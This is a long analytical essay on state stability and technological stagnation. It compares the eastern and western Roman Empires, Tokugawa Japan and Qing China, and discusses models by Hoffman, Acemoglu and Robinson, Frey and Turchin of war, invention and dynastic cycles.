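In 395 the western Roman Empire had the same army manuals, ploughs, roads, laws and religion as the eastern one, and some of the same enemies. The east looked no safer at first, since its emperor Valens had died in 378 in a catastrophic defeat by the Goths at Adrianople, about 200 kilometres from Constantinople.

The west then lost province after province. Goths sacked Rome in 410. In 439 the Vandals took Carthage and with it the taxes and grain of North Africa, which had paid for much of the western army. The government could then afford fewer soldiers, which led it to lose still more revenue. The west had nine emperors in its last 21 years, several of them chosen by the general Ricimer, until the officer Odoacer deposed the last one in Italy in 476. According to a 2024 review, *The New Roman Empire*, Kaldellis's history of the eastern state, presents the same century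 in the east as a time of recovery and growth.

Slow technical change cannot explain this difference, because it was common to both halves of the empire. Insecure emperors cannot explain it by themselves either, because the undivided empire had survived frequent usurpations for centuries. Wikipedia's *List of Roman emperors* counts more than a hundred usurpations or attempts between 27 BC and 455, about one every four or five years.

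The eastern and western halves of the Roman Empire are a closer match than Egypt and Mesopotamia because they had been one state, but the comparison is imperfect because the east was richer and had more cities. The east's richest provinces lay behind the straits and a sea that it controlled, while the west's were open to anyone who crossed the Rhine and marched to Spain. The comparison shows that technological stagnation alone was not enough to keep a state stable, but it doesn't show which of the east's advantages mattered most.

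### Walls, taxes, consent and bribes

The oldest explanation is the site of Constantinople. It stands on a peninsula with water on three sides, and in 413 the government finished a line of walls across the fourth. The historian Mark Whittow held that the empire survived the Arabs mainly because its capital was too far from their starting point and had strong land walls. By contrast, Ctesiphon, the Persian capital, lay little more than 100 kilometres from Arabia. Haldon adds that Asia Minor's south-eastern mountains and hard winters kept Arab armies from settling there, although de Rosen asks why the caliphs did not send men who were used to the cold.

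Whittow's explanation accounts well for the contrast with Persia but less well for the contrast with the west. From 402 the western emperors lived at Ravenna, behind marshes that were also very hard to attack, yet they still lost their provinces. A secure capital can save a government only while people outside it still send money and men.

Haldon's explanation is that the Byzantine state went on assessing and collecting taxes through the worst of the crisis, and used them to pay soldiers and officials. Losing territory also helped, as Sainer summarises the argument in *Review of The Empire That Would Not Die*, because a smaller empire had fewer distant provinces with interests of their own, and the remaining elites depended more on Constantinople for office and income. Church and state also taught that loyalty to the emperor and correct Christian belief went together, and most people in Asia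 Minor already shared the official doctrine, unlike many in Syria and Egypt.

De Rosen accepts the shared religion but thinks Haldon proves the loyalty of the capital's elite much better than that of provincial elites, whose loyalty mattered more. Another difficulty is that the west also had taxes and paid officials, and lost them along with its territory. Effective taxation is partly a result of survival as well as a cause. It helps explain how the east got through the seventh century, once something else had left it a core territory to tax.

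Kaldellis asks why people kept paying taxes. In *The Byzantine Republic*, he argues that the state belonged to the Roman people and the emperor was only its custodian. A new emperor needed public acclamation, and an unpopular one might hear insults in the Hippodrome, the capital's racecourse, before anyone tried to remove him. On this view, revolts were part of how the system worked. They replaced the emperor but left the office, the law and the tax system in place. In his reading of the evidence, Justinian was the only emperor between 500 and 1200 who openly defied the people's verdict and kept his throne. His troops massacred rioters in the Hippodrome in 532.

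In his interview with Thought Economics, Kaldellis points out that nobody seriously proposed dividing the empire among heirs, that there were no great peasant uprisings, and that the state almost never lost its power to tax even its richest subjects. He thinks enough people believed, if grudgingly, that they were better off under this government than under any other available. He also notes that most leading figures in any reign came from the provinces and kept their ties there, so the court knew what was going on.

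This is the best explanation of why so many coups did so little damage to the state. A rebel general wanted to be emperor of the Romans, much as an ambitious Egyptian governor wanted to be king of all Egypt, so he had good reason to keep the tax offices running for his own use. The argument is weaker as a claim about popular power. Angelakis (2019), in *Byzantine Political Theory*, objects that the empire had no formal means of popular participation and that soldiers and elites also chose emperors, so treating revolt as an exercise of popular sovereignty goes too far. Dumbarton Oaks counts 38 rulers who fell to domestic enemies, only one of whom was killed by a mob, though a crowd's refusal to defend an emperor could matter as much as an attack on him.

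Comparisons with other states also pose a problem for Kaldellis's account. The western empire had the same Roman tradition of acclaiming emperors and still collapsed. Historians of the Ottoman Empire and Ming China have found that public opinion limited rulers there too, without any Roman inheritance. If most large monarchies worked this way, that cannot explain why Byzantium lasted so much longer. The account also risks circularity, since much of the evidence for consent is that people paid and served, which is what consent is supposed to explain.

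Replacing emperors by force could also weaken the empire. In 1071 the Seljuk Turks captured the emperor Romanos IV at Manzikert, in the far east of Asia Minor, and soon let him go. His rivals deposed him in his absence and then blinded him, and he died of the wounds. Over the next ten years, generals fighting for the throne hired Turkish troops and let them into one town after another. By 1081 the empire had lost most of Asia Minor, more through these civil wars than through the battle.

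The strategist Edward Luttwak attributes the empire's survival mainly to diplomacy. StrategyPage's *Book Review* summarizes his argument that the eastern empire had too many enemies to use up its small, expensive and carefully trained army in decisive battles. Emperors preferred to collect intelligence, offer titles, trade and marriages, and pay one enemy to attack another. Edge Induced Cohesion's *Book Review* (2016) quotes Luttwak's claim that the state could "generate disproportionate power from whatever military strength could be mustered". In the 440s, the eastern government agreed to pay Attila, king of the Huns, 2,100 pounds of gold a year, and he later turned west and invaded Gaul and Italy.

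Few specialists would dispute this preference. A 2010 review of *The Grand Strategy of the Byzantine Empire* calls it well established before Luttwak wrote. It is less clear that it explains the empire's survival. The London Review of Books notes that his book runs from Attila to 1204 and leaves out the period from 1261 to 1453, when the empire still had skilled diplomats but kept losing territory. Luttwak also writes that "all states have a grand strategy, whether they know it or not". If so, having one does not distinguish the states that survived from those that fell. Western emperors had also paid and hired foreign peoples, until the money ran out. Such diplomacy depended on gold, and so on the taxes that Haldon and Kaldellis set out to explain.

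Geography and wealth best explain why the eastern empire outlived the western one, and a shared idea of the state best explains why the eastern empire did not split when its rulers fell. Neither explanation depends on technological stagnation.

### The crusaders in 1204

The idea of one indivisible state weakened in the late twelfth century. Kaldellis says in the interview that warlords never carved off provinces to rule on their own, but Cheynet (1996), in *Pouvoir et contestations à Byzance (963-1210)*, devotes part of a chapter to the rise of provincial autonomy between 1180 and 1203. Isaac Komnenos, a relative of the imperial family, ruled Cyprus independently from about 1185 until Richard I of England took it from him in 1191. Cheynet's book describes provinces that stayed loyal as long as imperial protection seemed worth the taxes. Kaldellis says in his history of the empire that a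 few ruling families had gathered so much wealth that provincial elites had less chance of rising through state service, and so less reason to support the state.

A quarrel over the throne then brought in a foreign army. In 1195 Alexios III deposed and blinded his brother, Isaac II. Isaac's son escaped to the west and promised a crusading army an enormous payment if it restored his father. The crusaders arrived in Venetian ships in 1203, Alexios III fled, and Isaac and his son became joint emperors. They could not raise the money. Early in 1204 another usurper had the son strangled, and in April the crusaders stormed the walls along the harbour from bridges hung on their ships' masts.

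The coups of 1195 and 1204 contributed more to the loss of Constantinople than any others in Byzantine history. No new technique decided the siege. Attacking sea walls from ships was an old method, and earlier fleets had failed against a better-defended city. Kaldellis gives more weight to the long expansion of the Normans and crusaders into the eastern Mediterranean. But that expansion had been under way for more than a century, so it better explains why a western army was available than why it came to Constantinople when it did.

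### Ottoman cannon in 1453

The empire that returned to Constantinople in 1261 was much weaker. Haldon's *Byzantium at War* describes it as reduced by the early thirteenth century to a second- or even third-rate remnant, dependent on western politics and Italian trading cities. In the 1340s rival emperors fought another civil war, and one of them brought in Ottoman soldiers from Asia Minor. In 1354 the Ottomans occupied Gallipoli, on the European side of the straits, and did not leave. By 1450 the emperor held only Constantinople, part of southern Greece and a few other small territories.

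His dynasty, the Palaiologoi, had by then kept the throne for almost two centuries, longer than any before it. Kaldellis's explanation, according to the 2024 review of his history, is that foreign conquerors had already removed the other great military families who might have challenged the dynasty. Emperors in Byzantium's last century were also fairly safe from their subjects, partly because the empire had so few left. The higher share of peaceful endings that Kuzenkov finds after 988 therefore does not show that the state was healthier.

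In April 1453 the Ottoman sultan Mehmed II besieged Constantinople with perhaps 80,000 men against about 7,000 defenders. He had dozens of cannon. The largest, cast by the Hungarian founder Orban, fired stone balls of around half a tonne. Over seven weeks the guns broke down stretches of wall that had kept out every army from the land side for a thousand years. The defenders filled the gaps at night with earth and timber. Mehmed also had ships dragged overland into the harbour, which forced the defenders to spread their men more thinly. On 29 May his troops broke through at a damaged section.

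The cannon clearly helped, and an Ottoman siege in 1422, with fewer and weaker guns, had failed. But Bayezid I had nearly taken the city without them. He blockaded it from 1394, and its people were starving when the Central Asian conqueror Timur defeated and captured him near Ankara in 1402, which gave the city another half century. The cannon founder Orban had reportedly offered his services to the last emperor, Constantine XI, who could not afford to keep him. An empire with the revenue of 1050 could have hired Orban, manned the walls and sent an army to relieve the siege, so the guns probably explain why Constantinople fell in 1453 and not some years later. It was likely to fall at all because the empire had lost the provinces that had paid for its defence, most of them to enemies without gunpowder.

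## Did peace stop military invention, rather than the other way round?

Byzantine armies adopted the stirrup and the stone-thrower because their enemies were already using both. The Tokugawa shoguns had no such enemies for more than two centuries, and their gunsmiths went on making matchlocks. Rulers pay for better weapons when they expect to need them, and a ruler who has beaten everyone who could challenge him has no reason to. On this reading, weapons stopped changing because there was peace, so Japan's long peace is poor evidence that old weapons make a state stable.

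### A contest between two rulers

The economic historian Philip Hoffman (2012) turned this idea into a model in *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?* He asks why Europeans dominated gunpowder weapons by the 1700s, even though gunpowder came from China and armies all over Eurasia had used it expertly. Hoffman thinks competition among European states, historians' usual answer, can't explain this alone, and he uses his model to show why some rivalries produce better weapons and others produce nothing.

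Two rulers want a prize worth *P*, such as a province or a throne. Each decides whether to pay a fixed cost *b*, for example to set up an army and a tax system to support it. A ruler who pays it then buys an amount *z* of military effort at *c* per unit, where *c* is higher for rulers who find it harder to raise money and men. If only one ruler pays the fixed cost, he takes the prize without a fight. If both pay, each ruler's chance of winning equals his share of their total effort.

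If both take part, ruler 1 can expect

*P*·*z*₁/(*z*₁ + *z*₂) − *c*₁*z*₁ − *b*.

He keeps adding effort until one more unit gains him only what it costs, which happens when *P*·*z*₂/(*z*₁ + *z*₂)² = *c*₁. For ruler 2 the condition is *P*·*z*₁/(*z*₁ + *z*₂)² = *c*₂. Adding the two equations gives the total effort:

*z*₁ + *z*₂ = *P*/(*c*₁ + *c*₂).

Ruler 1's share of that effort, and so his chance of winning, is *c*₂/(*c*₁ + *c*₂). After he has paid for his effort he has *P*·*c*₂²/(*c*₁ + *c*₂)² left, so he takes part only if

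*P*·*c*₂²/(*c*₁ + *c*₂)² ≥ *b*.

Ruler 2 takes part only if *P*·*c*₁²/(*c*₁ + *c*₂)² ≥ *b*.

Suppose the prize is worth 100 and the fixed cost is 10. If both rulers pay 1 per unit of effort, they buy 50 units between them and have equal chances of winning. Each can expect to gain 25 before the fixed cost, which is more than 10, so both fight. If ruler 2 instead pays 4 per unit, he would have a one in five chance of winning and could expect to gain only 4 before the fixed cost, so he stays out. Ruler 1 takes the prize unopposed and ends up with 90, compared with an expected 54 from war. He has no reason to buy more effort.

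In the model, weapons improve through learning by doing. Each unit of effort gives gunners, engineers and gunsmiths another chance to find something that works better, so improvement depends on total effort. They learn from 50 units of effort in the first case and learn nothing in the second. With these figures, total effort also falls abruptly, from about 32 units to zero, when ruler 2's costs exceed about 2.2 times his rival's and he drops out.

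An even contest therefore brings war and better weapons, while a lopsided one brings peace and leaves weapons as they were. Peace and stagnation here have a common cause, the gap in strength between the rulers, and neither causes the other. Anyone who looked only at the outcomes would still find that they occur together.

Hoffman's model does not let rulers bargain, a gap that Fearon's work makes obvious. In the even contest each ruler ends up with 15, but they could have split the prize and had 50 each. The model is therefore better at explaining how much rulers spend on a war than why they have one.

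### Japan after 1615

The model fits Japan well. In the sixteenth century dozens of lords had similar resources, and they copied and mass-produced a foreign gun within a generation. After 1615 no lord had resources close to the shogun's. The shogunate's controls also worked like a higher fixed cost, since a lord who began to arm risked his domain and his family before he fought anybody. In the example, a fixed cost above 25 would keep at least one ruler out, even between equals.

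The shogun had no reason to buy better weapons either, which distinguishes Hoffman's explanation from one based on gun control. A government that wanted an advantage over its lords could have forbidden them flintlocks and equipped its own troops with them. The shoguns knew about flintlocks from the 1640s but did not do this. Gun orders at Sakai also fell only some decades after the fighting ended, as one would expect if peace reduced demand.

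Morillo (1995), in *Guns and Government*, asked the related question of whether guns created strong governments or strong governments made good use of guns. This is hard to settle from European history, because guns and governments developed together over centuries. In Japan, however, a developed gun arrived in a known year, 1543. If guns caused the growth of mass armies and tighter government, those changes should have come well after 1543, since guns played little part in Japanese battles for several decades.

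Morillo finds that Japan's move to mass infantry began before guns arrived. He argues that foot soldiers can face a cavalry charge only if each man trusts his neighbour not to run. That trust usually comes from drill, which requires a ruler who can gather large numbers of men and feed them while they train. Mounted warriors could learn to fight in small groups within their own families, so they did well under weak governments. From 1477 Japanese lords were building small, closely run domains that could support mass infantry, and when guns came, the lords gave them to these infantry armies.

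This is good evidence that the gun did not transform Japanese politics by itself. Its method is the most useful part for the present question, because when a technology arrives from outside on a known date, historians can see which changes were already under way.

### The long Qing peace

China is a larger test case, and the outcome there was worse. In *Ways of War*, the historian Tonio Andrade summarises his comparison of Chinese and western European warfare from 900 to 1900. He argues that China kept up with Europe, or stayed ahead, until well into the eighteenth century. Scholars had long believed that it fell behind soon after guns reached Europe in the fourteenth. In the sixteenth century, the general Qi Jiguang trained his musketeers in advanced drill about forty years before similar drill seems to have appeared in Europe. Like European armies, Chinese armies of the time also shifted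 from cavalry to infantry, raised the proportion of men with firearms and used many printed manuals.

Andrade explains both the progress and its end by how often China was at war. His survey of conflicts, described in a Reed College article on his book *The Gunpowder Age* (2016), found that China and Europe fought at roughly the same rate from about 1300 to 1750. After that, European states kept fighting while China entered what he calls "the great Qing peace". The Qing dynasty had destroyed its last strong rival on the steppe, the Zunghar state, in the 1750s, and Andrade thinks the decades that followed may have been the least warlike in Chinese history. According to a review at Bookish Asia, he identifies a mild military stagnation from 1450 to 1550 and a serious one from 1760 to 1839. Britain then won the Opium War of 1839–42 easily.

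Andrade rejects the older view that Confucian conservatism held China back. The contrast between periods supports him, since Confucian officials served the state both when Qi Jiguang was drilling his musketeers and when the army decayed. Andrade also gives a practical reason why Chinese guns stayed light into the sixteenth century, which can look like backwardness. Chinese cities had huge earthen walls that cannon could not break, so gunners aimed at people.

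Britain was industrialising, so part of the military gap in 1839 came from British progress and would have opened even if Chinese armies had kept improving at their old pace. Andrade accepts that industry mattered but thinks the long peace may have mattered more. China's defeat alone can't show which mattered more, because it reflects only the difference between the two armies.

The peace was also far from complete. Qing troops fought in Burma in the 1760s and Nepal in 1791–92, and from 1796 the dynasty spent eight years suppressing the White Lotus rebellion in central China. The journal review *Age of Gunpowder* calls the Nepal campaign militarily unimpressive and says it led to no reform. In 1809–10 the government had to ask the British and the Portuguese for help against pirates on its southern coast. The review blames negligence and arrogance as well as circumstances.

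These wars count against a simple link between fighting and invention, but they fit Hoffman's model better. Pirates, rebels and the kingdom of Nepal could embarrass the Qing, but none of them was a match for the empire. The government could win slowly with what it had, or buy peace, and still stay in power. After the 1750s, it faced no opponent strong enough to make having poor weapons dangerous.

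Hoffman and Andrade disagree about when China fell behind Europe in gunpowder weapons. If Europeans dominated by the 1700s, as Hoffman argues, China was falling behind while it was still fighting as often as Europe, so peace can't be the main reason. Hoffman points to military conditions as well as political incentives. Much of China's fighting was against mounted archers from the steppe, and slow-loading guns were less useful against them than against the infantry and fortresses that European armies faced. If Andrade is right that parity lasted well into the eighteenth century, peace can explain much more of Europe's lead.

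On either view, Qing success eventually harmed the dynasty, because stability produced stagnation, which weakened the state's defence against outsiders. Andrade suggests that countries which win too completely become vulnerable to enemies from regions where war is more frequent.

### Rulers with reasons to fear inventions

Peace can make rulers indifferent to new weapons, but fear of losing power can make them block inventions of any kind. Acemoglu and Robinson call this second motive the political replacement effect. They argue that a ruler can tax the wealth an invention creates only while he remains in office, and that nobody can credibly promise to compensate him after he loses power.

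They give three reasons an invention might weaken a ruler's hold on power. New techniques may enrich people who then pay for a challenge to him. They may also change which places are dangerous. A ruler who knows that two provinces out of ten are disloyal can post all his troops there, but if a new industry changes who gains and who loses, he has to spread the same troops over all ten. Finally, a ruler who has survived for years has shown that he suits existing conditions, and he may not suit new ones.

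Suppose, in their model, that an invention would raise a country's output by 10%. The ruler's subjects can replace him, at a cost that depends partly on luck. The average cost, as a share of output, is his advantage in office, *μ*. Suppose that blocking the invention triples this advantage, because the arrangements that protect him stay in place. But blocking it also gives his subjects another reason to replace him, since his successor would allow it. His chance of staying in power is then ½ + *μ* if he allows the invention and ½ + 3*μ* − 0.1 if he blocks it, up to a maximum of 1. When he compares the two, he multiplies the first by 1.1, because he would be ruling a richer country.

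| Advantage in office (*μ*) | Chance of staying if he allows it | The same, times 1.1 | Chance of staying if he blocks it | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.55 | 40% | Allows it |
| 0.2 | 70% | 0.77 | 100% | Blocks it |
| 0.5 | 100% | 1.10 | 100% | Allows it |

A ruler with no advantage in office allows the invention because his subjects would probably throw him out if he blocked it. With these figures, only rulers with an advantage between about 0.08 and 0.41 block it. A foreign threat narrows this range, because a richer country is harder to conquer. If the invention also made the ruler 10% more likely to survive an invasion, only those between about 0.11 and 0.33 would block it.

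Acemoglu and Robinson illustrate the middle of the range with Austria and Russia in the early nineteenth century. Emperor Francis I of Austria refused to approve a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country". Russia under Nicholas I held back railways and industry for similar reasons until it lost the Crimean War in 1856. It then built railways quickly, and the industrial towns helped to produce the revolution of 1905, much as officials had feared. In Britain a secure aristocracy let industry grow even though this lowered the value of land.

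These cases show that rulers sometimes blocked inventions for political reasons, but they are weaker evidence that blocking worked. Revolution broke out in Vienna in 1848, thirteen years after Francis died, even though the empire had held back industry. The classification of rulers as secure or insecure is also loose. Prussian landowners opposed industry before 1850 and tolerated it afterwards, which Acemoglu and Robinson explain by saying the landowners had become more entrenched. Without a separate measure of security, it is hard to see what case would not fit the theory. Acemoglu and Robinson call their historical readings speculative and say that such a measure is needed.

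One interpretation of Tokugawa policy is that it was "calculated conservatism", meant to make the regime last. On this view, trade and foreign contact would have strengthened groups that competed with the regime. The best example is the ban on large ships, which the shogunate imposed while many lords might still have become rivals and dropped after Perry arrived. This fits the prediction that a foreign threat would change the policy.

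The shogunate may have kept such rules through the eighteenth century, when it looked completely secure, because its security depended on them. In the table, the ruler in the middle row is certain to keep his throne if he blocks the invention but has only a 70% chance if he doesn't. As long as he blocks it, he looks as safe as the ruler in the bottom row, but his safety depends on the ban. A long record of security therefore doesn't show which kind of ruler he is, and we can find out only when something arrives that he can't block.

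Hardly anybody in Japan was asking for better guns, so officials had little need to suppress new designs. Peace therefore explains the country's static gun design better than fear of invention does, though fear does explain the limits on ships and foreign trade.

### One state and few sponsors

In *How Progress Ends* (2025), the Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey offers a third explanation, which doesn't require a ruler who fears invention. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's page on the book, decentralised societies are better at exploring new technologies, but bureaucracies are needed to spread them widely, and stagnation follows when institutions fail to adapt.

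Central control hinders exploration because most new ideas look bad to most sponsors. In the McKinsey interview *What the history of progress and innovation tells us about disruption*, Frey compares a Soviet aircraft engineer with the founders of Google. The engineer could ask the army for money and then perhaps a few other bodies, and if they refused, his project ended. One investment firm turned Google down in 1999, but others agreed to invest.

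Frey applies the same argument to Europe and China. After Rome fell, Europeans who displeased one government could move to another. When Louis XIV outlawed Protestantism in France in 1685, Huguenots took their skills to England, the Netherlands and the German states. Chinese inventors had no comparable choice, and an ambitious scholar did best by becoming an official. Frey thinks Song China (960–1279) was very inventive for its time, but mostly in techniques that served the state, such as surveys of the soil that helped officials set taxes. The Claremont Review of Books mentions a harsher example from his book, in which the Qing government executed the lexicographer Wang Xihou in 1777 over a dictionary where he had printed the emperor's name.

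A ruler who unifies a region usually gains central control and freedom from rivals together. The Soviet Union helps to separate their effects because it was extremely centralised but had a very strong enemy. Frey (2025), in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*, contrasts its early successes in space with its failure in computing, where centrally directed laboratories could not match the experiments of Silicon Valley. Rivalry with the United States kept Soviet rockets and missiles close to the frontier for decades despite central planning. This supports Hoffman's emphasis on rivalry in the case of weapons, and Frey's emphasis on central control for much other technology.

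The Soviet case also counts against the idea that stagnation brings stability. The Soviet economy slowed, and then the state collapsed. Technological stagnation was probably one of the reasons, since a country that falls behind a competitor has less to offer its people and its army. In Frey's account, stagnation is a symptom of institutions that can't adapt, so there is no reason to expect it to make them safer.

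Central governments also don't suppress all technology. In Engelsberg Ideas' *The fragile equilibrium of technology, liberty and power*, Paul Tucker, a former central banker, cites research by the economist David Yang and colleagues, who found that surveillance in China reduces protest and that protest leads the state to invest more in advanced surveillance. A ruler who fears for his position may therefore promote some inventions and hold others back. Frey's example of soil surveys fits this pattern, as does the Byzantine emperors' secrecy over Greek fire.

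### Peace with invention and war without it

Peace alone does not stop military invention. European powers fought few wars against each other between 1815 and 1914, but they replaced smoothbore muskets with rifles, then with breech-loaders and machine guns. They were well matched, and each expected that it might have to fight the others. Governments and private firms tested weapons on ranges and sold them abroad, and colonial wars gave them some practice. Hoffman's model would have to count preparation for war as effort too, but its main point still holds, since the lack of a dangerous rival stopped weapons from improving in Japan and China.

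Wars also often fail to produce new weapons, as in Japan before the Portuguese landed and in Egypt's First Intermediate Period. War gives people a reason to look for something better, but they can only find what their materials and knowledge allow. Morillo describes how the Japanese learned a great deal about drilling infantry and running their domains, which improved their organization rather than their weapons.

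Civilian life still changed in peacetime. Japanese farm yields and incomes rose under the Tokugawa, and unified China developed large markets in which regions could specialise. The case that peace caused stagnation is much stronger for weapons than for farming or crafts.

### What the dates can separate

Each explanation implies a different order of events.

| Explanation | What should come first | What else should appear in the records |
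|---|---|---|
| Static weapons caused peace | Weapons stop changing while wars are still going on | Wars become rarer as rivals learn each other's strength |
| The lack of a rival stopped invention | One side wins, then spending and orders fall | People know of better weapons and don't ask for them |
| Rulers blocked invention | An invention appears, then a ban | Smuggling, petitions and fines; bans relaxed under foreign threat |
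| Central control stopped invention | Unification, even if strong enemies remain | Civilian techniques slow down as well as weapons |

Japan is the clearest case. Guns were spreading and armies were changing up to the decades when the wars ended, so static weapons cannot have caused the peace. The lack of orders for flintlocks matches the second row of the table, and the ban on large ships matches the third. Static weapons could still have helped the peace last, because no lord could surprise the shogun with a new gun until the 1860s.

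The evidence for China is harder to use because Andrade dates both the stagnation and the peace to 1760–1839. If a historian infers stagnation partly from the absence of war, the dates will match whatever actually happened to the weapons. A better test would date the techniques separately, using surviving guns, training manuals, workshop prices, and the weapons' range and accuracy. If peace was the cause, decline should begin some years after the Zunghar defeat, as experienced officers retired and workshops lost orders.

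*The Gunpowder Age*, a review of Andrade's book in World History Connected, reports his argument that Chinese military development later resumed, which would be hard to explain if culture had been the obstacle. But the recovery was slow, even after a strong enemy had returned. The Opium War had little effect at first, and a broad movement to build modern arsenals and ships emerged only in the second half of the nineteenth century. The lack of a rival may explain why the army decayed, but it can't explain why rebuilding took so long after a rival had arrived and won.

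Testing whether unchanging technology itself keeps a state stable requires a society whose weapons stayed the same for some reason other than peace. Early Egypt comes closest. Its soldiers kept using the simple bow in civil war as well as under a single king, yet the Old Kingdom still broke up.

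## Why did China's dynasties keep falling while its techniques changed slowly?

Marx wrote that Asian societies stayed the same while their states constantly dissolved and were refounded. China fits this description well, which makes it the hardest case for the view that slow technical change holds a state together. About ten dynasties ruled all or most of the country between 221 BC, when the Qin first unified it, and 1912, when the last emperor abdicated. Nearly all ended in revolt, a coup or invasion.

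China's system of government changed much less than its ruling families did. The Sui dynasty began to choose officials by written examination around 600, and the examinations lasted until 1905 with a few interruptions. The Mongols, who ruled China as the Yuan dynasty, brought them back in 1315. The Qing held their first examinations within two years of taking Beijing. A candidate in 1850 studied the same four Confucian books, with the same commentary, as a candidate in 1350.

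Techniques changed quickly under the Song (960–1279) and more slowly afterwards. A farming handbook of 1313 illustrates many tools that Chinese farmers still used around 1900. Farming still changed in other ways, as maize and sweet potatoes arrived from the Americas. *A Trap at the Escape from the Trap?* (Korotayev, Malkov and Grinin, 2014) lists these crops, better varieties of older crops, harder work on each field and newly cleared land among the reasons why China could feed far more people in 1850 than in 1700.

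### How a fixed ceiling can break a government

When a society's techniques stand still, its land and farming methods limit how many people it can feed. The historical sociologist Jack Goldstone argued in 1991 that population growth under this limit harms the government as well as the poor. *Long-Term Population Cycles in Human Societies* (Turchin 2009) sets out Goldstone's reasoning. Food prices rise, real wages fall, and hungry villagers move to the towns, where they riot. Powerful families also have more sons, who compete for government posts and form rival factions. The army and the bureaucracy cost more every year, and the government cannot raise taxes fast enough to pay for them. When it goes bankrupt, it loses control of its soldiers, and disappointed members of the elite join or lead popular revolts.

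Men who had failed the civil service examinations or lost government jobs led some of China's largest rebellions. Hong Xiuquan failed the examinations four times before he led the Taiping rebellion, which killed at least twenty million people between 1850 and 1864. Huang Chao, whose revolt crippled the Tang dynasty in the 880s, had also failed them. The Ming government closed many of its postal stations around 1630 to save money, and Li Zicheng, who lost his job as a result, led the rebel army that took Beijing in 1644.

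Turchin, a population ecologist, points out that shortage of land alone would not make a society swing between growth and collapse. If hunger slowed growth at once, the population would level off at the number the land could feed. A swing requires something that responds late, as foxes go on multiplying after rabbits have begun to run out. Turchin suggests that government savings and civil war respond late in this way. He uses the term "secular cycle" for the resulting swing from growth and order to crisis and state breakdown, which takes two or three centuries.

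### One cycle in numbers

Turchin first modelled this in his book *Historical Dynamics* (2003), using population and the state's reserves. Turchin and Korotayev (2006), in *Population Dynamics and Internal Warfare*, extended the model to include internal war:

d*N*/d*t* = *r*·*N*·(1 − *N*/*K*) − *δ*·*N*·*W*

d*S*/d*t* = *ρ*·*N*·(1 − *N*/*K*) − *β*·*N*

d*W*/d*t* = *a*·*N*² − *b*·*W* − *α*·*S*

*K* = *k* − *c*·*W*

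*N* is the population, *S* is the state's store of grain or other wealth, and *W* is the intensity of banditry, revolt and civil war. The left-hand sides are their rates of change per year, and none of the three can fall below zero. *K* is the population ceiling, at which farmers grow only what they need to eat. The closer *N* comes to *K*, the less each farmer has left to pay in tax.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
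|---|---|---|
| *r* | Yearly population growth rate when land is plentiful | 0.015 |
| *ρ* | Yearly tax per person when land is plentiful | 1 |
| *β* | Yearly state spending per person | 0.25 |
| *k* | The ceiling in peacetime | 3 |
| *c* | How far war lowers the ceiling, as farmers abandon exposed fields and canals decay | 2 |
| *δ* | How deadly war is | 0.1 |
| *a* | How often encounters between people start a conflict | 0.01 |
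| *b* | How fast fighting dies down by itself | 0.05 |
| *α* | How well a state with money suppresses fighting | 0.1 |

The values are Turchin's. He and Korotayev did not publish all of them, and Niemeyer and Niemeyer (2015) got the full set from him for *Generating Upward Sweeps in Population Using the Turchin–Korotayev Model*.

If one unit of population stands for 20 million people, the peacetime ceiling is 60 million, close to the peaks of 50 to 60 million that China reached before the eleventh century. The equations then give roughly this cycle.

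| Year | Population (millions) | Taxes as a multiple of spending | Reserves, in years of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 2.5 | 6 |
| 50 | 33 | 1.8 | 51 |
| 109 | 45 | 1.0 | 56 |
| 160 | 52 | 0.5 | 36 |
| 216 | 56 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 241 | 22 | 2.5 | 6 |

The government saves money until the population reaches three-quarters of the ceiling. After that it spends more than it collects, but it can draw on its reserves to keep the peace for another century while the population keeps growing. When the reserves run out, nothing restrains the fighting. Within fifteen years war is killing about 5% of the people every year, and the ceiling has fallen to 39 million. After 25 years the population is 60% smaller. The survivors have plenty of land and can pay taxes again, so a new government restores order and the cycle restarts, all without any invention or invasion.

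The reserves in this example are far too large. Even at its peak in the late eighteenth century, the Qing treasury held only about two years of revenue. A real government would go bankrupt much sooner after its first deficits, so the model predicts the order of events better than their dates.

In this model, invention helps keep the peace by delaying deficits. If new crops raised the ceiling from 60 to 80 million in year 109, the first deficit would come about 56 years later. Korotayev, Zinkina and Andreev (2016), in *Secular Cycles and Millennial Trends*, think that population growth in farming societies gave people a reason to look for ways to feed more mouths from the same land, and that what they found usually only delayed the collapse. To avoid deficits altogether, the ceiling would have to rise by at least 0.375% a year, a quarter of *r*. Japanese harvests per unit of land rose by only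 about 0.1% a year under the Tokugawa. Halving government spending per person would also only delay the first deficit, which would come at a population of 52.5 million instead of 45 million.

So a fixed technical ceiling can itself produce crises, as long as the population keeps growing towards it.

### Counting revolts

If the theory is right, unrest should be much more common when the population is falling than when it is growing. Turchin checked this for periods when one dynasty ruled China, using a list of internal wars that J. S. Lee published in 1931. The last column of the table adds the main events of each decline.

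| Cycle | Growth phase | Unrest per decade | Decline phase | Unrest per decade | What happened in the decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Han | 200 BC–AD 10 | 1.5 | 10–40 | 10.8 | A usurper lost power in a peasant revolt |
| Eastern Han | 40–180 | 1.6 | 180–220 | 13.4 | Revolts, then rule by warlords |
| Sui | 550–610 | 5.1 | 610–630 | 10.5 | Revolts; the Tang took power |
| Tang | 630–750 | 1.1 | 750–770 | 7.6 | A general's revolt; the dynasty survived |
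| Northern Song | 960–1120 | 3.7 | 1120–1160 | 10.6 | Invaders conquered the north |
| Yuan | 1250–1350 | 6.7 | 1350–1410 | 13.5 | Revolts; the Ming took power |
| Ming | 1410–1620 | 2.8 | 1620–1650 | 13.1 | Revolts, then the Manchu conquest |
| Qing | 1650–1850 | 5.0 | 1850–1880 | 10.8 | The Taiping and other revolts; the dynasty survived |

On average, unrest was more than three times as common in the decline phases. Turchin and the historian Sergey Nefedov found an even larger gap in seven European cycles, two each in ancient Rome, England and France and one in Russia. Those cycles averaged 0.6 events per decade during growth and 3.8 during decline. In all fifteen cycles, unrest was more common during decline, as predicted.

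This evidence is weaker than it looks. War kills and displaces people, so nearly any theory would predict a falling population in the decades with the most fighting, whatever started it. The Chinese figures are also hard to interpret because they come from tax registers. The recorded population fell from about 60 million under the Western Han to 21 million in the census of AD 57. Turchin accepts that such drops partly reflect officials losing track of taxpayers, but historians disagree about how much.

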